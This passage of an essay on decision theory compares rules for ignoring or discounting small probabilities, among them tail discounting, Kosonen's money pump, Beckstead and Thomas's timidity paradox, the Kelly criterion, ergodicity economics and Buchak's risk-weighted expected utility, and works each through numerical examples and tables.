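B is the same as A except that one of A's 10-dollar results becomes 100 dollars. But after dropping the 100-dollar prizes and rescaling the remaining probabilities, the agent values A at 0.50/0.99 × 10 = 5.05 dollars and B at 0.49/0.98 × 10 = 5 dollars, so it chooses A.

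An agent could instead ignore improbable states of the world, such as a particular number coming up. Kosonen shows that this can make preferences cyclic. Suppose the threshold is 2% and a machine draws a number from 1 to 100. Lottery A pays 1,000 dollars on 1 or 2 and otherwise nothing, B always pays 10 dollars, and C pays 1,000 dollars on 1 and otherwise 1 dollar. The agent prefers A to B, because a 2% chance of 1,000 dollars has an expected value of 20 dollars. It prefers B to C, because it ignores the 1% chance of drawing 1. But it prefers C to A. These two lotteries pay the same on 1 but different amounts on 2, so 1 and 2 are separate states with a probability of 1% each. The agent ignores both, and on every other number C pays 1 dollar while A pays nothing.

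### Tail discounting

Tail discounting, which Kosonen attributes to Beckstead and Thomas, avoids these problems. The agent orders a lottery's outcomes from worst to best, removes a total probability of t from each end, and takes the expected utility of what remains. If Q is the quantile function of the utilities, the result is

∫ Q(s) ds from t to 1 − t, divided by 1 − 2t.

This is a trimmed mean of the utilities, except that if two lotteries tie, the agent compares their full expectations. In Kosonen's example with a 3% threshold, A and B both have a trimmed mean of 0.48/0.94 × 10, or about 5.1 dollars, so the agent uses the full expectations and correctly chooses B.

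Pruss proposed a slightly different rule for his game. Instead of removing the extremes, the agent replaces them with the values at the two cut-off points, a procedure that statisticians call Winsorising. The difference matters for insurance. Suppose the owner of the 300,000-dollar house has no other risks and uses a threshold of 0.5% at each end. The owner would pay at most the following for full cover:

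| Chance of fire | Expected value | Tail discounting | Pruss's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6% | 1,800 | 303 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 1,515 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 30,000 | 28,788 | 30,000 |

With tail discounting, the price the owner will pay for protection rises gradually from zero once the risk exceeds the threshold, but the owner undervalues protection against a 1% risk by about half. Under Pruss's rule, the owner will pay the full expected loss above the threshold, but the price jumps from $0 to $1,500 at the threshold.

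As with the median, it matters whether the agent applies the rule to a single deal or to everything it cares about. Kosonen points out that someone who already thinks they have a reasonable chance of going to heaven would have to pay Pascal's mugger. A thousand quadrillion happy days would then be in the middle of the distribution, so trimming would not remove them. The agent can avoid this by measuring each outcome against what would have happened had it done nothing. But Kosonen notes that a similar rule with such a baseline must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

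### Diseases, sudden jumps and the inverse lottery

Commenters on Sotala's post raised three objections. One imagined that eating badly adds a one-in-a-million chance of getting each of a million different diseases. Someone who considers the diseases one at a time ignores them all and eats badly. But if the risks are independent, the chance of getting at least one disease is about 63%. The decision should not depend on whether a doctor describes a million diseases or one category called "illness".

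Another commenter replied that Sotala's rule already pools all deals with the same probability, so many small risks can add up to more than one expected event. The commenter conceded that pooling only risks with exactly equal probabilities would make little sense. Tail discounting provides a better answer because it depends on the distribution of how good or bad the results of eating badly are, which the names of the diseases don't affect. With a threshold of 0.5%, a 63% chance of illness counts almost fully.

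Tail discounting does not help if the risks come from separate decisions. If a million foods each carry a one-in-a-million risk of a different disease, an agent who judges each food separately will still eat them all. Pruss's answer is to apply trimming to whole policies. His example is someone who might live forever and keeps turning down the same tiny chance of a huge benefit. Each refusal looks reasonable, but the policy of always refusing almost certainly gives up an infinite amount of value.

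The second objection is that the rule makes behaviour jump suddenly. Under Sotala's rule, someone who will live for 80 years should ignore a catastrophe that happens on average every 80.01 years, but should make preventing it the main purpose of their life if it happens every 79.99 years. A commenter replied that lifespans are uncertain, so concern would fade gradually. That would require a different rule, because even with an uncertain lifespan, the expected number of catastrophes is a single number that is either above or below R.

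Another commenter considered increasing the weight of an event smoothly as the expected number of occurrences rose from 0.01 to 1, but realized that this would not work either. If the catastrophe is bad enough, even a minute weight makes it outweigh everything else, so the jump merely moves from once in 80 years to once in 8,000 years. Tail discounting has the same problem. If t is 1 in 1,000 and a loss is a billion times as bad as the cost of preventing it, the agent does nothing until the risk reaches t, but pays to prevent the loss once the risk exceeds t by about one in a billion. The commenter concluded that only bounded utility would remove the problem.

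In the inverse lottery, 10,000 people take a free ticket. Of these, 9,999 receive 1 dollar each and one has to pay 20,000 dollars. A ticket loses about 1 dollar on average, and the organiser makes a certain profit of 10,001 dollars. But anyone who ignores probabilities of 1 in 10,000 thinks the ticket is worth 1 dollar and takes it.

Tail discounting gives the same answer if t is at least 1 in 10,000. Considering a policy helps a person who would play often, since someone who plays every day for 30 years has about a two in three chance of losing at least once. But it doesn't help 10,000 people who each play once, because each follows the best policy by their own standards, even though together they are certain to lose.

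Kosonen discussed this kind of mismatch between individuals and groups in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addiction Paradox*. If people ignore small probabilities, an option can be better in prospect for every individual but worse for the population. Kosonen accepted this and rejected the principle that whatever is better in prospect for everyone is better overall. Rejecting it is a serious drawback, because the principle would otherwise be a reason not to ban the inverse lottery unless somebody objected to taking part.

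### Kosonen's money pump

Tail discounting violates the independence axiom. Suppose an agent removes 1% from each end. It would rather have nothing than toss a coin to win 1 dollar or lose a million, since each result has a probability of one half. Now suppose the agent will receive 1 dollar with probability 0.98, and will otherwise get whichever of these two options it has chosen:

| Choice for the other 2% | Loses a million | Gets nothing | Gains 1 dollar | Value with t = 1% |
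|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| The coin toss | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

The agent now prefers the coin toss, because trimming removes the 1% chance of losing a million. The agent would have this preference however large the loss was.

Kosonen used this reversal to construct a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent certain to be worse off than it could have been. The agent starts with the coin toss as its choice for the 2% case, but if that case arises, it can swap the toss for nothing. It knows that it would swap, which makes its position worth 0.99 instead of 1, so it will pay up to about a cent in advance to give up the option to swap. But it could have had the same lottery for free by not swapping.

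The agent could avoid paying by resolving never to swap. But if the 2% case arose, it would have to accept an even chance of losing a million dollars when it could have walked away. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, considers this unreasonable even for someone keeping to an earlier plan. Kosonen concludes that the money pump makes ignoring small probabilities less plausible, and that much of the argument applies to other views that violate independence. The median and M_n also violate independence.

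In practice the pump extracts very little money. If the gain is 1 dollar, the agent would pay at most about t dollars, which is less than a trillionth of a cent at Monton's threshold. The more serious problem is that the agent would arrange in advance to take a gamble that it would regard as terrible when the time came. Someone who ignores small risks might reply that calling this irrational assumes what Kosonen has to prove, as Kosonen acknowledges in a footnote.

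### The devil's 50,000 trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) showed that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. In the paper's example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of about 2 × 10^-22, and dies that night.

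Beckstead and Thomas define the three features as follows, in slightly simplified form:

- A theory is timid if, for some payoff, no increase in its size can make up for a reduction in its probability, however slight we require that reduction to be.
- A theory is reckless if, for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, some finite payoff with that probability is better than the sure one.
- A theory is non-transitive if it ranks A above B and B above C, but does not rank A above C.

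The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory isn't timid, we can start with any sure payoff and make a series of trades, each an improvement, until the probability of a payoff is as low as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect must be better than the sure payoff, so the theory is reckless.

The table applies several rules to the devil's offers:

| Rule | Trades accepted | Final ticket |
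|---|---|---|
| Sotala's rule with R = 1, for someone who can use one ticket | 0 | 1 year for certain |
| Expected utility, with every year counting equally up to ten billion and no value beyond that | 10 | 99.0% chance of 10^10 years |
| Median | 692 | 50% chance of 10^692 years |
| Ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000 | 9,205 | 1 in 10,000 chance of 10^9,205 years |
| Monton's threshold | About 35,000 | About 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of 10^35,000 years |
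| Expected value | 50,000 | 2 × 10^-22 chance of 10^50,000 years |

Maximising expected value is reckless, and every other rule in the table is timid. With Buffon's threshold, for example, the person refuses the 9,206th trade however many years it offers, although it lowers the chance of success by only one in ten million. By then, however, they have exchanged a certain year of life for a ticket that fails 9,999 times in 10,000. A rule can therefore avoid recklessness in the strict sense and still lead to a choice that most people would call reckless. The capped utility function stops the trades much earlier because it limits the value of the reward.

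Someone who ignores improbable states and compares two tickets at a time ends up with non-transitive preferences. If they break ties by expected value, they accept all 50,000 trades. But they prefer the original ticket to the final one, because in that comparison they ignore the state in which the final ticket works.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that each way out has serious drawbacks. On timid views, events in remote parts of space and time that the agent cannot affect can change which action is best, just as the possibility of heaven does under tail discounting. Reckless views conflict with plausible dominance principles when payoffs have no upper limit, and they rank any chance of an infinite reward above every finite reward. The same problem arises for years of suffering, and they find it even harder to believe that additional years of suffering eventually stop mattering.

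The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responded in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people can do without formal decision theory and sometimes violate it without being irrational. This would excuse the dying person from following any one rule through all 50,000 trades. But they would still have to stop somewhere, and would then be refusing an offer almost identical to the one they had just accepted.

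## Maximising the growth rate of wealth

The long-run argument assumes that the available bets do not depend on earlier results. This is false when an agent keeps staking the same money, because a loss leaves less to stake next time. Schwarz opens *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* with an extreme case. A player starts with 1 pound and can bet all their money on each toss of a fair coin. Heads returns three times the stake, and tails loses it.

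Betting everything multiplies expected wealth by 1.5 on each toss, which is more than any other way of betting achieves without borrowing. After 100 tosses the expected wealth is 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10^17 pounds. But the player goes bankrupt unless all 100 tosses land heads, which has a probability of about 8 × 10^-31. This is a form of gambler's ruin, in which a player goes bankrupt almost surely even though every bet is favourable.

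Houshalter concedes too much here by saying that maximising the expected total is the best rule over infinitely many bets. Ruin becomes more certain with more tosses, so a long run is a reason against maximising expected wealth.

### The Kelly fraction

Suppose the player instead stakes a fixed fraction f of current wealth on every toss. Heads multiplies wealth by 1 + 2f and tails multiplies it by 1 − f. After N tosses with H heads, 1 pound has become

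(1 + 2f)^H × (1 − f)^(N − H).

If N is large, H is probably close to N/2, so the logarithm of wealth grows by about

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 2f) + ½ ln(1 − f)

per toss. The derivative of g is zero when 1/(1 + 2f) = 1/(2(1 − f)), which gives f = 1/4. This is the Kelly fraction, after John Kelly, who proposed maximising the growth rate in 1956. For a bet that wins b times the stake with probability p and otherwise loses it, the fraction is

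f = (p(b + 1) − 1)/b,

or the expected profit per pound staked, divided by the odds. If the expected profit is negative, the player bets nothing.

With a quarter staked, heads multiplies wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.75. The growth rate is ½ ln(1.125), about 0.059 per toss, so wealth typically grows by about 6.1% a toss. Maximising the growth rate is equivalent to maximising the geometric expectation, which is the product of a lottery's outcomes, each raised to the power of its probability. At the Kelly fraction, a quarter in this case, the geometric expectation reaches its maximum of 1.5^½ × 0.75^½ ≈ 1.061. The ordinary expectation at that stake is 1.125.

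| Fraction staked | Growth rate per toss | Median after 100 tosses | Mean after 100 tosses | Chance of a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.045 | 88 | 429 | 0.994 |
| 1/4 (Kelly) | 0.059 | 361 | 130,000 | 0.956 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 4.9 billion | 0.46 |
| All | minus infinity | 0 | 4 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^-31 |

A player who stakes half their wealth doubles it with heads and halves it with tails, so they typically end with about what they started with. Their mean final wealth is still almost 5 billion pounds, because a few runs with unusually many heads pay enormous sums. Breiman showed in 1961 that, in the long run, the Kelly strategy is best both for reaching a large target quickly and for the size of the player's fortune after many rounds.

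### Median wealth and other quantiles

The Kelly player also has the highest median in the table. *The Kelly system maximizes median fortune* (Ethier, 2004) argues that this property is desirable and proves that the system has it under more general conditions than in Ethier's 1988 work. If a player repeats a two-outcome bet independently N times, always staking the same fraction f, median wealth is exactly (1 + bf)^m × (1 − f)^(N − m), where m is the median number of wins. The fraction that maximises the median is therefore the Kelly fraction for a bet whose chance of winning is m/N instead of p.

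For 100 tosses of a fair coin, m/N is one half, so the two fractions coincide, but they can differ considerably over short runs. *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events* (Long, 2026) extends the result to bets with more than two outcomes and gives an example with three rounds and a 60% chance of winning each. The median number of wins is two, so at even odds a player who maximises median final wealth stakes a third of their wealth, while the Kelly fraction is a fifth.

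For a single toss of Schwarz's coin, Q(0.5) is the worse of the two results, so the player stakes nothing. Under Long's definition, which resolves ties upwards, the player stakes everything.

Long also proved that if the player maximises any fixed quantile strictly between the lowest and highest outcomes, the best fraction approaches Kelly's as N grows. The table gives the fractions for Schwarz's coin:

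| What the player maximises | 10 tosses | 100 tosses | 10,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(0.05) | 0 | 13% | 23.8% |
| Q(0.25) | 10% | 20.5% | 24.5% |
| Q(0.5) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Q(0.95) | 70% | 37% | 26.2% |
| Expected wealth | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mean of quantiles behaves in the same way. M_n of final wealth is at most the highest quantile in the average and at least 1/(n − 1) of it. Over many tosses, dividing wealth by a fixed number barely affects the growth rate per toss, so someone who maximises M_n also ends up staking close to a quarter. This holds even if n equals N.

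The quantile rules agree in the long run with maximising the expected total when payoffs add up. When payoffs multiply, the rules agree in the long run with each other and with maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, but never with maximising expected wealth. An orthodox agent can have logarithmic utility, and so can also stake a quarter.

As He, Jiang and Kou (2020) point out in *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization*, Ethier's result compares only policies that stake the same fraction each time. A player who can vary the fraction can get a higher median. With two tosses, staking a quarter each time gives a median of 1.125 pounds. The player could instead stake 40 pence on the first toss and stop with 1.80 pounds if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the player stakes the remaining 60 pence and ends with 1.80 pounds if the second toss lands heads. This plan has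 a 75% chance of 1.80 pounds and a 25% chance of nothing, so its median is 1.80 pounds.

Over 100 tosses, a plan of the same kind has a median of about 3,200 pounds, compared with 361 for Kelly, but leaves the player with nothing almost half the time. The player would also not want to finish such a plan, because after losing the first of two tosses, staking the last 60 pence has a median of zero, compared with 60 pence for keeping it.

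He and colleagues found similar problems for an investor who trades continuously in shares and a safe asset. They then asked what an investor who cannot commit to future choices would do, considering only strategies in which the amount at risk is a linear function of wealth. An investor who maximises the median keeps a floor of wealth in the safe asset and invests the rest as Kelly recommends. One who maximises a quantile below the median takes no risk at all, and for quantiles above the median no stable strategy of this kind exists.

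### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1963 had attacked another argument from repeated bets, spent decades criticising the Kelly criterion. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), he conceded that the probability that a Kelly player will beat him approaches 1 as the number of plays grows. But he denied that this gave him a reason to play the same way, because he had his own tastes for risk.

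In Schwarz's game, a player whose utility is the square root of final wealth has a best fraction of one half, whether there is one toss or a million. The tosses are independent and the square root of a product is the product of the square roots, so the expected utility of N tosses is the expected utility of one toss raised to the power N. The same fraction maximises both, so the best fraction does not move towards a quarter as the number of tosses grows.

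After 100 tosses, the Kelly player has about a 96% chance of being richer than the square-root player. But under the square-root player's utility, staking half is as good as a sure 130,000 pounds, and staking a quarter only as good as a sure 7,200. Someone with utility −1/w for wealth w is more cautious than Kelly and stakes about 12%, again regardless of the number of tosses.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts that maximising expected log wealth is optimal only for logarithmic utility, and that even a very long run of good bets can end badly. He simulated 1,000 runs of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake:

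| Strategy, starting with 1,000 | Median final wealth | Runs that grew more than 100-fold | Runs that ended above 1,000 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 17,269 | 166 | 870 | 18 |
| Half the Kelly stake | 8,043 | 1 | 954 | 145 |

Ziemba defends the Kelly criterion as a practical guide for investors who want high long-run growth, and recommends smaller stakes for those who want more security. He also cites Harry Markowitz's point that, with probability 1, there comes a time after which the Kelly investor stays ahead of a rival who keeps to a portfolio with a lower growth rate. Markowitz thought this justifies saying that Kelly does better in the long run, but not that somebody with a finite life should follow it.

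In another defence, *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, Thorp (1975) likewise acknowledges that any real application has a finite number of bets, so nobody reaches the limit. The practical question is how fast the chance of falling behind shrinks.

One reply does not depend on the number of bets going to infinity. Finkelstein and Whitley (1981) showed in *Optimal strategies for repeated games* that after any number of rounds, the expected ratio of a rival's fortune to the Kelly player's is at most 1. For example, someone who stakes half has 4/3 as much as the Kelly player after heads and 2/3 after tails, an average of 1. This is a good reason to use Kelly in a contest where only relative wealth counts. But it would not persuade the square-root player, who wants money for what it buys and does not care how much the Kelly player has.

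Some defenders also claim that the Kelly strategy maximises mean wealth given enough bets. The LessWrong post *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* rejects this, and Schwarz's coin example refutes it, since betting everything gives a higher mean than Kelly after any number of tosses.

*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) makes Paul Samuelson's point precise in a way that may help his opponents. In its model, expected utility maximisers choose a policy for a long process of multiplicative growth. For most utility functions, one or two very unlikely frequencies of good and bad results determine the best policy.

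The square-root player stakes half, which is the Kelly fraction for a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the chance that at least two thirds land heads is about 10^-26, but those outcomes contribute about half of the player's expected utility. The player with utility −1/w stakes as if only 41% of tosses will land heads. That function has an upper bound, so bounding utility from above does not remove the influence of unlikely events, and can shift it from unlikely large gains to unlikely large losses.

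Among utility functions of this family, only the logarithm leads the player to plan for the typical run. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether attending to rare events is a mistake. Someone who, like Houshalter, dislikes sacrificing most possible worlds for a very few will see their result as a reason to choose the logarithm. But the result does not show that Samuelson's preferences were irrational, since he could knowingly accept a policy that will almost certainly leave him poorer than Kelly.

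### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters thinks the choice should not be left to taste. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he argues that economists have wrongly treated expected values as if they described what happens to one person over time. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time equals its expectation. Wealth in Schwarz's game is not ergodic. If a player bets everything on each toss, their expected wealth grows by 50% per toss, but any one player almost surely goes bankrupt. In Peters's view, the expectation averages over parallel copies of the player who cannot share their winnings.

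Peters proposes that the player maximise the growth rate of wealth over time instead. When bets multiply wealth, this means maximising the expected change in its logarithm, as Kelly did. When bets add or subtract fixed amounts, it means maximising the expected change in wealth. So the same person should behave as if they had logarithmic utility in the first case and linear utility in the second. He suggests that many differences in how people take risks come from their circumstances rather than their psychology.

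Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) replied in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions, including those for one-off decisions, and its best-known justifications don't refer to time or parallel copies. This is right about the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, but Peters's criticism does apply to someone who defends maximising expected wealth by appeal to the long run.

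They also gave an example in which the growth rate is a poor guide. Someone has 10,000 dollars and faces three rounds of one of two processes:

- A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round.
- B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 in each round, and otherwise multiplies it by 10^-200,000.

A is certain to leave a tiny fraction of a cent, while B gives 10 million dollars with a probability of about 0.9997. But the expected change in the base-10 logarithm of wealth is −3 per round for A and about −19 for B, so someone who maximises the growth rate chooses A. The logarithm has no lower bound, so the threat of a loss close enough to total can outweigh everything else at any probability above zero, as in Pascal's mugging.

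Maximising the median does better here. Someone who does so chooses B for three rounds, and would still choose it for any number of rounds up to about 6,900, the point at which a disaster becomes more likely than not. It can therefore take thousands of rounds for Kelly and the quantile rules to agree.

Peters drew support from an experiment by Meder and colleagues, which Doctor and colleagues describe in detail. Participants began each of two treatments with about 1,000 Danish kroner, or 150 dollars, and made 312 choices between gambles with even odds. In one treatment the gambles added or subtracted money, and in the other they multiplied or divided it. Ten rounds drawn at random at the end of each treatment determined the payment, which had to lie between 0 and 4,000 kroner. Participants were more averse to risk in the multiplicative treatment, as Peters would predict.

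Doctor and colleagues objected that the analysis treated each choice as if it were the only one and were paid out, although participants received only the final amount. An expected utility maximiser would have considered how each choice affected that amount. They also suggested that people were more cautious with multiplication because its effects are harder to work out. Both explanations fit the change in behaviour, so the experiment does not distinguish between them. The payment rule also weakens the link to the theory, because ten rounds is a short run in which to pursue long-run growth.

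### A Kelly stake for Pascal's mugger

A commenter on *Against Expected Utility* proposed the Kelly criterion as an answer to the mugging, and linked to an earlier paper by Peters. In the commenter's example, someone with 10 dollars can pay 1 dollar for a 1 in 90,000 chance of a payoff of 100,000 to 1. The expected profit is about 11 cents. The commenter put the Kelly stake at about a hundredth of a cent, far below the 1 dollar price, so someone following the criterion would refuse the bet.

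The commenter entered odds of 1,000,000 to 1 by mistake. With the stated odds, the fraction is

(100,001/90,000 − 1)/100,000 = 1.11 × 10^-6,

and the stake is about a thousandth of a cent. The correction makes the case for refusing stronger. Someone with logarithmic utility would buy the ticket for 1 dollar only if they had more than about 434,000 dollars. The commenter was also right that Kelly players behave more and more like expected value maximisers as their wealth grows relative to the bet.

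The formula can be rewritten as f = p − (1 − p)/b, so the Kelly fraction is always below p, however large the prize. If a mugger's promise has a probability of 10^-16, the player never chooses to stake more than that share of their wealth. But the mugger sets the stake. Suppose the player has 10 dollars and must hand over either 5 or nothing. Paying lowers the logarithm of wealth by 0.69, and at a probability of 10^-16 the prize in dollars would need about 3 quadrillion digits to make up for this. Yudkowsky's 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger than that, so logarithmic utility doesn't protect the player against every mugger, although it does protect them against ordinary lotteries.

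The answer depends even more on the prize being money. A player who loses money has less to stake on every later toss, so losses multiply. A rescue team doesn't stake the lives it has already saved on the next rescue. If it saves nobody today, it can still save 100 people tomorrow, and the total is the sum of the two days. The growth rate of lives saved therefore has no special importance, so the reason for taking the logarithm no longer applies.

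Applying the rule to lives anyway gives absurd results. The rescue team's plan has a 20% chance of saving nobody, so its geometric expectation is 0^0.2 × 16^0.5 × 100^0.3 = 0. A team following the rule would rather save one person for certain. It could avoid this by counting everyone alive, including the 8 billion people whom the plan does not affect. The plan then raises the geometric expectation by almost exactly 38, the expected number of lives saved.

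With that baseline, the team would still refuse to give up one life for Sotala's 10^-21 chance of 10^100 lives, because the chance adds about 2 × 10^-19 to the expected logarithm, while losing one life subtracts about 10^-10. But this assumes that each further life matters less as the total grows, whereas Houshalter's agent counts every life equally.

Money that a charity will later spend on saving lives is a harder case. Suppose the charity plays Schwarz's game with its budget for 100 tosses, and each pound it has at the end saves one life. Betting everything saves the most lives on average but almost certainly saves nobody, while betting the Kelly fraction saves a median of 361 lives. The charity can calculate a growth rate because its budget multiplies, but if every life counts the same, the growth rate alone is no reason to prefer the Kelly fraction to betting everything. The charity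 would need an argument for ranking lotteries over lives by something other than their expected value.

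## Risk-weighted utility and expected shortfall

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues for ranking lotteries by something other than their expectation, and her argument applies to a single bet as much as to a thousand. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she describes two people who would both rather have 50 dollars than an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. Alice needs exactly 50 dollars for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second 50 dollars as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of 50 than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory has to explain both preferences with a utility function on which the second 50 dollars adds less than the first, which seems right for Alice but wrong for Bob.

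Buchak sees decision theory as an account of how to choose means to one's ends. Utility measures how much an agent values each end, and probability measures how likely an action is to achieve it. She argues that these don't settle what to do, because two people can agree on both and still disagree about whether to secure something good or take a chance on something better. Orthodox theory says everyone must settle this by averaging utilities weighted by their probabilities. Buchak thinks people may settle it differently, just as they may have different ends.

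She therefore adds a risk function, r, which gives a weight to each probability. Let u_1, u_2, ..., u_m be the utilities of a lottery's outcomes from worst to best, and let P_k be the probability of getting the kth outcome or a better one. The lottery's risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u_1 + r(P_2) × (u_2 − u_1) + ... + r(P_m) × (u_m − u_(m−1)).

The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), the weight given to its probability p. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the expected utility. If r is convex, meaning it gets steeper as p increases, the agent is averse to risk.

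Suppose the rescue team has r(p) = p² and its utility is the number of lives saved. The plan saves at least 16 people with probability 0.8 and 100 with probability 0.3, so its value is

0 + 0.8² × 16 + 0.3² × 84 = 17.8 lives.

The team would rather save 18 people for certain than follow the plan, which saves 38 on average. With this choice of r, the team values a lottery at the expected result of the worse of two independent tries, because if one try has chance p of reaching a given level, both reach it with chance p².

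John Quiggin published the same formula in 1982, but he took the probabilities as given. In 1987 Menahem Yaari proposed a version in which utility is proportional to money, so an agent's attitude to risk depends only on the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such rules rank-dependent, because an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the others. Buchak's representation theorem derives an agent's probabilities, utilities and risk function separately from its preferences. This supports Houshalter's view that an agent can have a scale of value that does not include its attitude to risk.

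### Two charities and the Allais paradox

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, compares two ways to spend 50 dollars on fighting trachoma, an eye infection that causes blindness:

- A pays for surgery that cures one person for certain.
- B pays for lobbying for better sanitation, which has a 1% chance of sparing 101 people from blindness and otherwise achieves nothing.

Each person counts equally, so the expected values are 1 for A and 1.01 for B. With r(p) = p², B is worth only 101 × 0.01² = 0.0101, and the agent would prefer B only if successful lobbying helped more than 10,000 people. An agent with r(p) = p^1.003 is much less cautious but still prefers A, because B is worth slightly less than 1.

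An expected utility maximiser can also choose A, if helping 101 people has less than 100 times the utility of helping one. To find preferences that only the risk function can explain, we need more than one choice. The best-known example is a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and the four lotteries pay the following amounts in millions of dollars:

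| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| L2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| L3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| L4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer L1 to L2 but L4 to L3, and no utility function makes both choices maximize expected utility. L1 and L2 pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do L3 and L4, so independence requires anyone who prefers L1 to L2 to prefer L3 to L4.

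Under Buchak's formula, an agent can prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. Let 1 million dollars have utility 1 and 5 million have utility 2. With r(p) = p², L1 is worth 0.02 and L2 is worth 0.0121, while L3 is worth 0.9901 and L4 is worth 1. Winning on ticket 1 raises the chance of getting at least a million from 10% to 11% in the first choice, which adds 0.0021 to the weight, and from 99% to 100% in the second, which adds 0.0199. The agent therefore values the extra percentage point far more when it makes a prize certain.

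Some orthodox theorists reply that getting nothing from L3 is worse than getting nothing from L1, because the person will regret turning down a certain million. If the outcomes differ in this way, the common choices don't violate independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the worry that this makes decision theory trivial, since someone who can redescribe outcomes freely can make almost any choices fit the axioms.

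Buchak also cites a theorem of Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110, however wealthy they were. If they maximise expected utility and each extra dollar never adds more utility than the one before, they must also refuse an even chance of gaining money or losing 1,000 dollars, however large the possible gain. An agent with r(p) = p² and utility proportional to money would refuse the small bet but accept the large one if the gain were more than 3,000 dollars. It would also refuse the single bet that Samuelson's colleague turned down.

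### The mean of quantiles as a staircase

M_n is a rank-dependent rule in which utility equals value and the risk function is

r_n(p) = (⌈np⌉ − 1) / (n − 1)

for every p above 0. Its graph is a staircase with n − 1 steps of equal height, which come just after 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. For n = 4, the weight is 0 for probabilities up to 0.25, then 1/3 up to 0.5, 2/3 up to 0.75, and 1 above that. The rescue plan's value is 1 × 16 + 1/3 × 84 = 44, the same as the average of its quartiles. The median has a single step at one half.

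M_n never ranks a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it, but it can rank them equally, because raising the probability of a better outcome makes no difference unless it reaches the next step. Only a risk function that increases everywhere guarantees that the agent strictly prefers the better lottery. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, connects this requirement to Buchak's argument for her theory. She argues that if an action is a means to an agent's ends, any possible improvement in its results should count for something, though not necessarily in proportion to its probability. This argument does not support M_n, which gives some improvements no weight.

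An agent could try to repair M_n by using the weight 0.99 × r_n(p) + 0.01 × p. Every improvement would then count, but the cut-off at 1/n would disappear. A mugger whose promise was too improbable to affect M_n would need to offer only 100 times what would persuade an expected value maximiser. The same problem affects every risk function that increases everywhere, because such a function gives some weight to every probability above zero. If value has no upper limit, a large enough reward can then outweigh any fixed loss, which makes the rule reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's terms.

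Squaring the probabilities only makes the problem start at larger prizes. With r(p) = p², Bostrom's offer of 10^18 happy days at a probability of 10^-16 is worth only 10^-14 of a day, so the agent keeps the wallet. But it would hand over the wallet for the same chance of slightly more than 10^32 days. Similarly, the St Petersburg game is worth 3 dollars to this agent, but squaring all the prizes makes its value infinite.

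Rank-dependent rules satisfy the independence axiom only when the lotteries' payoffs rise and fall together. Ticket 1 pays less than ticket 12 in L3 but more in L2, so this restricted independence does not apply to the Allais choices. M_n is also additive for lotteries whose payoffs rise and fall together, because each quantile of their sum is the sum of their quantiles. The two 4% risks that affected M_20 only in combination were independent. If a single event caused both losses, the pair would not affect M_20 either.

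M_n violates independence, but never in the way that Allais described. The Allais preferences require r to rise more between 0.99 and 1 than between 0.10 and 0.11. Under M_n, r rises in equal, evenly spaced steps, so for every n, at least as many steps fall between 0.10 and 0.11 as between 0.99 and 1. So an agent can accept the Allais choices as a reason to give up independence and still have no reason to adopt M_n.

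This is because the rules weight good and bad outcomes differently. M_100 gives no weight to the best or worst 0.9% of a distribution. Risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p² gives the best 0.9% a weight of about 0.008% and the worst 0.9% a weight of about 1.8%, twice its probability. M_100 is also not especially cautious about ordinary bets. It values an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100 at about 48 dollars, close to the expected value of 50.

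### Value at Risk and expected shortfall

Banks have a practical reason to focus on bad outcomes, which they can measure with Value at Risk or expected shortfall. Value at Risk at the 5% level is a quantile of the losses, the smallest amount that losses have at most a 5% chance of exceeding. Expected shortfall at the 5% level is the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes.

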